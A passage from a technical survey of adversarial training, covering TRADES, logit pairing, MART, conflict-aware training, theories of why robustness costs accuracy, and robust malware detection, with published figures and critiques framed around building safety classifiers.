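Zhang and colleagues trained a small network and a wide one on CIFAR-10, limited input changes to 0.031 (about 8/255), and attacked both networks with 20 steps of PGD.

| Network | β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| Small | 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| Small | 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |
| Wide | 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
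| Wide | 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

As $\beta$ rises, gaining another point of robust accuracy means losing more clean accuracy. In the small network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. In the wide network, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased the natural error from 11.4% to 15.1% and reduced the boundary error from 39.5% to 28.3%. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

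The search for the worst image matters at least as much as the comparison of predictions. Zhang and colleagues also tried an older method that compares predictions on an image and on a copy with random noise. It had a clean accuracy of 94.64% but a robust accuracy of only 0.15%. Lengthening the attack on TRADES from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the wide network's robust accuracy at $\beta = 6$ only from 56.61% to 56.43%. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the attackers could see only the labels that a model returned. The changes needed to fool it were on average 11.41% larger than those needed to fool the runner-up.

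It is less clear whether the new loss caused the extra robustness, since Rice and colleagues matched it with early-stopped PGD training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that this comparison was not clean either. The TRADES code used a weaker penalty on large weights than Rice and colleagues did, a different random start for PGD, and a different setting for a component that normalises the network's internal values. Such details can change results by several points, about as much as the supposed advantage of one loss over another. The better-supported benefit of TRADES is that it lets the developer choose how to trade accuracy against stability.

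In a safety classifier, $\beta$ serves a different purpose from the threshold. Developers set $\beta$ before training, and it penalises instability on acceptable inputs as heavily as on dangerous ones. An attacker trying to get something dangerous past a filter has no reason to alter an acceptable input, so part of that penalty provides protection the filter may not need.

### Adversarial logit pairing

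TRADES was not the first loss to compare predictions on original and altered images. A year earlier, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had compared the logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. They trained on a mixture of original and altered images with the usual labels, then added a penalty on the squared distance between the two sets of logits $z$:

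$$L_{\text{mixed}} + \lambda\, \| z(x) - z(x') \|_2^2$$

They reasoned that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give both images the same label, but not that the two are more alike than any other pair from that class. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, the reported accuracy under attack was 27.9%, against 3.9% for the same training without the penalty. The attacks were targeted, meaning that each was designed to produce a particular wrong label, and took at most ten steps.

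Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 reduced the model's accuracy considerably, and with up to 1,000 steps accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model gave the label the attackers had chosen 98.6% of the time. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than in an ordinary network, which slowed the attack but didn't prevent it. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

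That reply left open whether the method worked when trained as intended. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions and attacked them with many more steps and up to 10,000 random restarts. They found a small benefit in some settings. On CIFAR-10, with the allowed change to each image set at twice the usual size, logit pairing had 10.7% robust accuracy, compared with 7.3% for training on a half-and-half mixture of original and altered images. On a reduced version of ImageNet, adding the penalty to training on altered images alone raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Adding it to training on the half-and-half mixture raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. They could not tell whether such gains were real or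 appeared only because the attacks still had trouble searching the loss surface.

Two variants need less compute because they don't require an attack during training, but both failed as defences. One pairs the logits of random unaltered images, and the other penalises large logits. On digits, their accuracy was 62.4% and 70.6% under the default attack, but only 4.1% and 5.0% under the strongest one. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy under the strongest attack was 0.0% and 1.7%.

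TRADES also compares predictions, so the failure of logit pairing doesn't show that doing so is a bad idea. Zhang and colleagues stress that their attack maximises the same divergence that the weight update then reduces, whereas the attack in logit pairing maximises a different quantity from the one the pairing term penalises. Engstrom and colleagues blame other departures from the min-max objective, including the loss on original images (which TRADES shares) and the use of targeted attacks during training. Nobody in this exchange isolated the cause with an experiment.

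### MART and misclassified images

An image the network already misclassifies has no adversarial examples in the strict sense, because there is no correct prediction for an attacker to change. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether such images should be treated differently during training. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then took the 13% it got wrong and an equal number it got right, and retrained the network several times, each time changing how training handled one of the two groups.

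Leaving the misclassified images unaltered during retraining drastically reduced the final robustness, while leaving the correctly classified images unaltered hardly affected it. Using a single-step attack instead of PGD on the misclassified images made little difference, but using it on the correctly classified images reduced robustness somewhat. Adding a stability term like the one in TRADES helped for both groups, but more for the misclassified images.

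The loss they built from this, called MART, scales the stability term by how unsure the network is of the true class:

$$-\ln p_y(x') \;-\; \ln\!\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\right) \;+\; \lambda\,\bigl(1 - p_y(x)\bigr)\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the altered image, as in Mądry's method. The second penalises the network for giving any single wrong class a high probability. In the third, the factor is 0.90 for an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.10, but 0.20 for one whose true class gets 0.80, like network A's input. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) follows the original in setting $\lambda$ to 6. With the same weight in both methods, MART never penalises instability more than TRADES does, and it penalises it less on images that the network already classifies well.

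The argument for the scaling is that a network that misclassifies an image can't be expected to classify the altered version correctly, but it can at least learn to respond to both in the same way. Wang, Zou and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier methods. But a filter gains nothing directly from responding consistently to a dangerous input it already misses, so any benefit has to come through the other loss terms or through better behaviour on new inputs.

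### Conflict-aware training

TRADES and the other mixed losses add their terms with a fixed weight, so each training step follows a fixed combination of two gradients. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that this is the wrong way to combine them. When the gradient of the loss on the original images and the gradient of the loss on the altered images point in different directions, they partly cancel, and training can get stuck at a poor compromise. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* separately reports a similar conflict between the stability term and the classification term.

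Xue and colleagues measure the conflict as the product of the two gradients' lengths and one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They prove that, for small changes, an upper limit on this number grows with the square of the attacker's budget. A rising upper limit doesn't show that the conflict itself rises, but they did find conflict in training runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their remedy is to choose the direction of the update instead of the weights. With $\varphi$ for the cosine of the angle between the gradients and $\gamma$ for a threshold that the developer sets, the update follows:

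$$g^* = \begin{cases} g_a + c\, g_c & \text{if } \varphi \le \gamma \\ g_c & \text{if } \varphi > \gamma \end{cases}$$

If the gradients point in roughly the same direction, the update uses only the original images. Otherwise the program adds $c$ times $g_c$, with $c$ just large enough to bring the result within a set angle of $g_c$, about 37° for $\gamma = 0.8$. At that setting, $c$ is 1.33 for two gradients of equal length at right angles.

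When the gradients conflict strongly, the rule favours clean accuracy. Suppose the gradients have equal length and are 150° apart. An equal-weight sum lies 75° from each, so a small step along it reduces both losses. The conflict-aware update lies 37° from $g_c$ but 113° from $g_a$, so a small step along it increases the loss on altered images. Xue and colleagues say that they give clean accuracy priority. They also motivate the rule with the case of exactly opposite gradients, where an equal-weight sum is zero, but their own formula also gives zero in that case.

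They compared a small network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with one trained on an equal-weight sum of the two losses. The first had 86.59% clean accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for the second. They also report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy with TRADES as the adversarial loss, on CIFAR-100 (by a smaller margin), and when fine-tuning large pretrained networks to recognise breeds of birds and dogs.

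A robust accuracy of 74%, from a small network with no extra data, would have beaten the CIFAR-10 record. But an appendix to the 2024 preprint of *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* reports only 35.17% for the same network under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Mądry's method reached 44.04%, although with a much larger network. With $\gamma = 0.9$, conflict-aware training raised clean accuracy to 90.09% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.72%, so the trade-off remained.

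Other results in the preprint suggest that the gradient misleads PGD. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255 reduced accuracy under PGD only from 74.42% to 70.33%. A larger budget should help the attacker more than that, and its failure to do so is close to one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. When the limit was on the total size of the change, an attack aimed at particular wrong classes left the conflict-aware network with 53.6% accuracy and the equal-weight one with 53.3%, so the advantage almost vanished. The preprint offers an attack that uses no gradients as evidence against this explanation, and under it the conflict-aware network kept 73.4% against 68.1%. But a network with ordinary training, which has no real robustness, kept 70.3% in the same test, so the attack is too weak to show whether the gradient misleads PGD.

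## Why robust training can lower ordinary accuracy

On CIFAR-10, all the losses described so far increase robustness but lower clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how this drop grows with the attacker's budget. Their network's clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced it to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. At 8/255, adding unaltered images to each batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

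Researchers disagree about why robust training can lower ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy may depend on patterns that a small input change can reverse, robust learning may need more data than the benchmarks contain, or current training methods may be poor. If the first explanation is right, some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable.

### A task where the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 ("dangerous") or −1 ("acceptable") with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

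$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$. Each weak feature is a noisy number that averages $\eta$ on dangerous inputs and $-\eta$ on acceptable ones, with a standard deviation of 1.

With $p = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.03$ and 10,000 weak features, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average and ignores the strong feature is therefore 99.9% accurate on unaltered inputs.

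An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift the weak features of a dangerous input from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, making them look exactly like those of an acceptable input. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the clean error is at most $q$ and the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, then:

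$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, q$$

### The proof

On most unaltered inputs, the strong feature is right and agrees with the weak ones. On the rest, a share of $1-p$, it is wrong and conflicts with them. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate when the strong and weak features agree, and $B$ its error rate when they conflict. The limit on clean error is then:

$$pA + (1-p)B \;\le\; q$$

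The attack reverses the weak features. An input whose strong feature is right now has weak features that point to the wrong label, so it looks exactly like an unaltered conflict input from the other class. The classifier gets the attacked input right only if it follows the strong feature. On the unaltered conflict input, following the strong feature is a mistake, and the classifier makes that mistake at rate $B$. So it is right on a share $B$ of these attacked inputs. By the same argument, it is right on a share $A$ of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is:

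$$pB + (1-p)A$$

High robust accuracy therefore requires a large $B$, but the limit on clean error caps $B$ at $q/(1-p)$. Because $p$ is at least one half, robust accuracy is highest when all the permitted errors are on conflict inputs, with $A = 0$, which gives the bound.

At 99% clean accuracy, the clean error $0.95A + 0.05B$ is at most 0.01, so $B$ is at most 0.20 and robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has $A = 0$ and $B = 1$, and scores 95% with or without the attack. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points. More training data cannot prevent this loss, because the bound applies even to a classifier built from the exact data distribution.

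Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature. In a linear classifier, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the average margin but lets the attacker remove 0.06, so minimizing the worst-case loss drives that weight to zero. Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked test digits from 14.95% to 74.65% and lowered accuracy on unaltered training digits from 98.38% to 94.05%. The adversarially trained classifier put no weight on pixels that were only weakly related to the label. Ordinary training on only the few most informative pixels produced an even more robust classifier.

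The task arguably overstates robust error, as do the alternating strips that Zhang and colleagues used, because both keep the original label after the attack. A classifier that changes its answer is then counted as wrong, even though the available evidence best supports the new answer.

### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs also contain informative patterns that an attacker can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

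$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in S}\, y f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the numerical example above, the attack lowers the strong feature's score from 0.90 to 0.84. It lowers a weak feature's score from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak feature is useful but fragile. Ordinary training does not penalize fragile features, because they lower its loss just as other useful features do.

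To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made two new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the first, they adjusted the pixels of a randomly chosen image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a given training image. They then gave the new image the training image's label. The new image should contain the features that the robust network uses and little other useful information. A network trained on these images without attacks had good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they made the images using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

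For the second version, they gave each image a new label, chosen at random in one variant, and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it that label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" and still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained on this apparently mislabelled set had good accuracy on the original test images with their correct labels.

Another network learned to recognise real cats from these small changes, so they cannot have exploited only the quirks of the first network. This is strong evidence that ordinary networks owe part of their accuracy to fragile features, which robustly trained networks have to give up. Independently trained networks tend to learn the same fragile features, which helps explain why images altered to fool one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built adversarial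 examples that do not exploit such features, so these features cannot be the only source of this vulnerability.

The experiment shows that fragile features are enough for good accuracy, but not that high accuracy requires them. People, for example, recognise cats without them. Tsipras and colleagues accept that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but argue that current networks would still lose accuracy when training takes away features they rely on.

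### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness can require many more training examples than ordinary accuracy does, even when an accurate and robust classifier exists. In its main model, the points in each of two classes are spread evenly around a centre, and the two centres are mirror images.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 on dangerous inputs and −1 on acceptable ones, with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use the feature values of a single dangerous example as its weights. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise nearly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 terms, so the classifier labels over 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

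Noise in the weights helps an attacker who can change each feature by 0.25, because the attacker can lower the margin by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum would be 10,000 if the weights were the true pattern, but it is about 40,700 when they come from one noisy example. The attacker can then lower the margin by about 10,200, slightly more than its average of 10,000, so robust accuracy falls to around half. Averaging four examples halves the noise and reduces the attacker's effect to about 5,400, which raises robust accuracy above 99%.

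Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the number of features $d$, but slowly enough that one example is still sufficient for 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, no learning method can be expected to do much better under attack than a classifier that gives every input the same label.

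How much extra data robustness requires also depends on how the data is distributed. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, so a classifier can remove any small change by first rounding each feature to the nearer value. This classifier needs no more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Most pixels in handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, which may be why robust training works so much better on digits than on photographs.

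These theorems explain low robust accuracy more directly than they explain a loss of clean accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, credit Raghunathan and colleagues with connecting the two. Raghunathan's group built an artificial problem in which adversarial training overfits, and in 2020 proposed robust self-training, which combines a clean and a robust loss and can also use unlabelled images. Yang and colleagues tested a version limited to labelled images. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.1%, depending on the weight given to the robust loss, compared with 83.5% for PGD training and 93.8% for ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower than that of PGD training. Because this version used no unlabelled images, it hardly tested whether more data would help.

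Better evidence comes from the CIFAR-10 record, where clean accuracy recovered to almost 94% as researchers trained on far more synthetic images. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training sets were very small, especially on digits, and lowered it as the sets grew. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation, the drop in accuracy should shrink with more data. Both results could be true if the drop first grows and then shrinks, but Tsipras and colleagues did not test training sets larger than the standard datasets.

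### Classes that are far apart

Yang and colleagues argue that real images allow a classifier to be both robust and accurate, so the training methods must be at fault when accuracy drops. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, or about 54 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, while the attacker can change each value by only 8 steps. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, the smallest such distance was about 24 steps after they removed three faulty examples out of 73,257.

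They then proved that a classifier can be perfectly robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, the input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays correct. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible images, this classifier would resist changes of nearly 27 steps. The theorem doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and a weak feature can take any value in either class.

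The theorem is sound, but the measurements do not show that it applies to photographs in general. Two images count as far apart if they differ a lot in just one colour value, and almost any two different photographs do. Data from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would also be far apart by this measure. In a sample of 60,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. Yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust. Large distances within a dataset show that some classifier could label those particular images robustly, perhaps by memorising them, but not that a classifier could do the same for new images.

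Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets rather than the underlying distributions. Their experiments with trained networks are more informative. After PGD training, a network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.5% of test images. With ordinary training, the figures were 100% and 93.8%. PGD training therefore lowered accuracy almost entirely on new images.

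They then added dropout, a standard technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. On house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached a clean accuracy of 96.66%. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved the clean accuracy of TRADES by less than a point, leaving it more than 7 points behind ordinary training. Part of the loss can therefore be avoided without new data, but how much depends heavily on the dataset.

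### What is proved and what is not

The three theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the classes overlap and that an attacker can reverse weak features. They prove that ordinary and robust accuracy then conflict, however much training data is available. Schmidt and colleagues assume that a good robust classifier exists and prove that finding it takes more examples than finding a good ordinary one. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes are separated and prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists, but they don't show how to learn it from a limited sample.

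Experiments are needed to determine which assumptions fit photographs, malware or text, and the answer may differ by task. A filter for descriptions of injury, covered later, showed no measured drop in accuracy. The explanations lead to different predictions. If current training methods cause the drop, a better loss function should recover clean accuracy on the same training images. If the cause is too little data, more images should recover it with the same loss function. If high accuracy depends on fragile features, neither change will recover all of it.

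### Changing the loss but not the data

Four recent methods change how a network learns from the standard training images, so they mainly test the claim that training methods cause the drop in ordinary accuracy. Three of them come from papers that share a lead author and baseline results, so they are not independent.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, ICCV 2025) reports that, in a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, an attack moved the raw class scores less on images that the network got wrong under attack than on images it got right. In networks trained without attacks and tested with random noise, the scores moved more on the images that the network got wrong. The result for the PGD-trained network contradicts the common view that robust networks lose accuracy because they have not learned the hardest altered images well enough.

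Wang and Liu conclude that robust training keeps the scores on hard images too constant, which leaves the decision boundary too close to those images. Alternatively, a network may respond weakly to any change in an image that is ambiguous to it. The group of failures also includes images that the network had already misclassified before the attack, so the measurement alone doesn't establish the cause. To address the problem, Wang and Liu add a loss term that encourages scores to change steadily, so that an image halfway between the original and the altered version gets scores halfway between theirs.

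Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that robustly trained networks fail to learn some useful features. Suppose 60% of a class's images show two recognisable features, 20% show only the first, and 20% show only the second. A network that has learned the first feature would gain from learning the second, but a newly learned feature is fragile. With Zhou and Pei's illustrative values, learning it lowers the average robust error by about 0.04 through the images that show only the second feature, but raises it by about 0.19 through the images that show both, because the attacker now has a second feature to exploit. Robust training therefore doesn't push the network to start learning the second feature, while ordinary training does. The calculation shows that this can happen, but not how often.

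Their method uses an ordinarily trained network as a guide. The robust network starts from the guide's weights and learns to match, on altered images, a softened version of the guide's predictions on the originals. A second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises unstable predictions, like the one in TRADES. How well an ordinary network works as a guide seems to depend on the size of the network being trained. Zhou and Pei tried five existing methods with such a guide. In a wide network, all five had higher robust accuracy than PGD training, and four had higher clean accuracy. In a small network, all five had lower robust accuracy than PGD training, and four had lower clean accuracy. This suggests that small networks lack the capacity to match the guide fully and be robust as well, a limit that none of the three main explanations emphasises.

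In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose the dummy-class method and question whether an altered image must have the same label as the original. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks trained with four different robust methods. On more than 80% of test images, the attack fooled either all four networks or none, and up to 40% of the altered images fooled all four. The researchers attribute this overlap to the shared training objective. But the networks also had the same design and training images, so fragile features or a shortage of data could explain the overlap equally well.

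Their method doubles the number of classes by giving each one a partner, such as "dummy cat" for "cat". Training steers original images mainly towards "cat" and altered ones mainly towards "dummy cat", but gives partial credit for the partner class. In use, both answers count as "cat". The partial credit proved essential, since a version without it did very well against a ten-step PGD attack but collapsed under AutoAttack.

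Ordinary PGD training gives up some clean accuracy without gaining robustness. The clearest evidence comes from *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026), which examined training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the changes to these images during training, or leaving the images out entirely, had almost no effect on robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the changes to the other correctly classified images severely damaged robustness.

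The method uses weaker changes on those borderline images and adds a consistency term. It makes two randomly distorted copies of an image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, attacks both, and blends the results. The term trains the network to make its prediction on the blend match the same blend of its predictions on the two copies before the attack.

The table gives each method's results for the same type of small network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

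| Source | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the three related papers | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Wang and Liu | PGD with steady scores | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| *Robust Alignment* | Weaker changes and consistency | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* | PGD with dummy classes | 88.81% | 58.61% |
| Baseline in Zhou and Pei | PGD | 83.92% | 43.77% |
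| Zhou and Pei | Ordinary network as guide, β = 0 | 86.54% | 50.01% |
| Zhou and Pei | Ordinary network as guide, β = 6 | 83.45% | 51.87% |

Steady scores and *Robust Alignment* improve both clean and robust accuracy, but each raises clean accuracy by less than a point. Wang, Liu and colleagues put the usual drop in clean accuracy, compared with ordinary training, at more than 10 points. Zhou and Pei report larger gains, but their PGD baseline scores 3 points lower under AutoAttack than the other papers' baseline. Their method still trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, since raising $\beta$ from 0 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points.

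If their results held up, dummy classes would be a breakthrough and would strongly support the view that training methods are to blame for the loss of ordinary accuracy. However, the step that merges "dummy cat" with "cat" happens outside the network, so an attack on the network's own scores can move an image from one to the other without changing the merged answer. An attack aimed at the merged answer could lower the reported 58.61%. The gains were also uneven. With TRADES, dummy classes reduced clean accuracy from 79.67% to 77.74% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only half a point. On CIFAR-100, adding them to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 56.56% to 70.71% but left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged, at 25.20%. Two later papers by the same lead author report much lower figures, yet claim the best balance so far for small networks and leave dummy classes out of their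 main comparisons.

Apart from that unsettled case, new losses have recovered only a small part of the missing accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the largest recovery came with far more images and larger networks. This suggests that a shortage of data is the main cause on that benchmark and that wasteful methods contribute less. Fragile features could still be a cause, because a network that has seen more images may have found robust features to replace some of the fragile ones.

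## Malware detectors and false alarms

The perturbation sets used for photographs do not suit malware. A program either calls a particular operating-system function or does not, so an attacker cannot change that feature slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel. Altered malware must also run and still do its damage, while an altered photograph only has to look the same. The defender can ignore harmless programs altered to look malicious and consider only malware altered to look harmless, because honest developers do not want their software flagged, as Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*.

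Grosse and colleagues worked with 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. They described each app by 545,333 zeros and ones, where a 1 means the app has a certain feature, such as permission to use the camera. Each value can only change from 0 to 1 or back, so they limited the number of changes instead of their size. To keep the malware working, they only added features, at most 20 per app. After these changes, most of their networks missed 60% to 80% of the malware they had previously caught.

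The researchers then tried a looser form of adversarial training, retraining their networks with altered malicious apps. For one network, using 100 of these apps reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but using 250 raised it to 79%. The researchers had made the altered apps only once, against the original network, and suggested putting the attack into the training loss instead.

### A loss with an attacker on one side

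Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, did this for Windows programs. They used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless programs, and described each by which of 22,761 Windows functions it calls. Their attacker may add any number of features but remove none:

$$S(x) = \{\bar{x} \in \{0,1\}^m : \bar{x}_j \ge x_j \text{ for every feature } j\}$$

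With only three features, malware described by (1,0,0) could stay as it is or become (1,1,0), (1,0,1) or (1,1,1). Each missing feature doubles the number of versions, so with 22,761 features no program could try them all.

The inner maximisation applies only to malware. For a batch of $s$ programs, of which the first $r$ are malicious, the objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{s}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{\bar{x} \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, 1) \;+\; \sum_{i=r+1}^{s} L(\theta, x_i, 0)\right]$$

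The label 1 means malicious and 0 means harmless. Unlike TRADES, this loss asks for stability only on malware.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four ways of searching for the worst version, each with 50 steps:

- **Fixed rounding** lets features take values between 0 and 1, follows the gradient in steps of 0.02, and finally adds each feature whose value has passed a set threshold.
- **Random rounding** does the same but draws a new threshold for each feature, so a feature that has reached 0.3 has a 30% chance of being added.
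- **Many at once** adds, at each step, every feature with an above-average effect on the loss, and keeps the worst version it has visited.
- **One at a time** adds only the feature with the largest effect at each step.

They also tested the method of Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's score for "harmless" instead of its loss and is labeled "harmless score" in the tables. The test set had 3,800 programs of each kind.

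| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Fixed rounding | 92.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| Random rounding | 91.3% | 11.8% | 5.7% |
| Many at once | 92.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| One at a time | 91.6% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Harmless score | 90.8% | 4.3% | 14.0% |

The next table shows the evasion rate, the share of malware that each network passed as harmless after an attack. The rate includes malware that the network would have missed without an attack. Each column is a different attack.

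| Training | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many at once | One at a time | Harmless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Many at once | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| One at a time | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
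| Harmless score | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Training with random rounding gave the best protection by far. Every other network missed more than two thirds of the malware under at least one attack. Training against the attack that changes one feature at a time protected well against that attack but hardly at all against most others, much as training on FGSM images failed to protect against PGD on CIFAR-10.

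Al-Dujaili and colleagues link the success of random rounding to the variety of malicious examples used in training. The network that used random rounding was trained on about four times as many distinct malicious examples as the ordinary network, while the one trained one feature at a time had hardly any extra. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only six networks.

### Why false alarms rise

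Random rounding changed accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the network caught about 91 more of the 3,800 malicious programs and wrongly flagged about 137 more of the harmless ones. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that altered malware can look like harmless software, so a network that learns to flag one also flags some of the other.

The three-feature example shows how this happens. Suppose a harmless program is described by (1,1,0). The malware described by (1,0,0) can add the second feature and become identical to it. The loss then penalizes the network whether it labels this list "malicious" or "harmless". Tsipras and colleagues assumed this kind of overlap in their theorem.

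More generally, a detector that resists this attacker cannot treat features typical of harmless software as evidence that a program is harmless, because malware can acquire all of them. It has to rely on features that malware has and cannot drop. When a harmless program shares those features, the detector can no longer use the program's harmless features to offset them.

How much the false positive rate rises depends on the search. It did not rise with "many at once", and the harmless-score method nearly halved it but missed more malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues did not compare the networks at a common false positive rate, so some of these differences may come only from the networks' different thresholds. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) compared detectors of malicious software packages with the threshold set to a 1% false positive rate, and found that adversarial training raised overall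 detection by about 1%.

### The reported rates of 67% and 85%

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives much worse figures, stating that adversarial training raised false positives to 67% in the Android study by Grosse and colleagues and to 85% in a study of malicious PDF files. The 67% figure is a mistake, because Grosse and colleagues give it as the attack's success rate after retraining, down from 73%. They report no false positive rate for the retrained networks.

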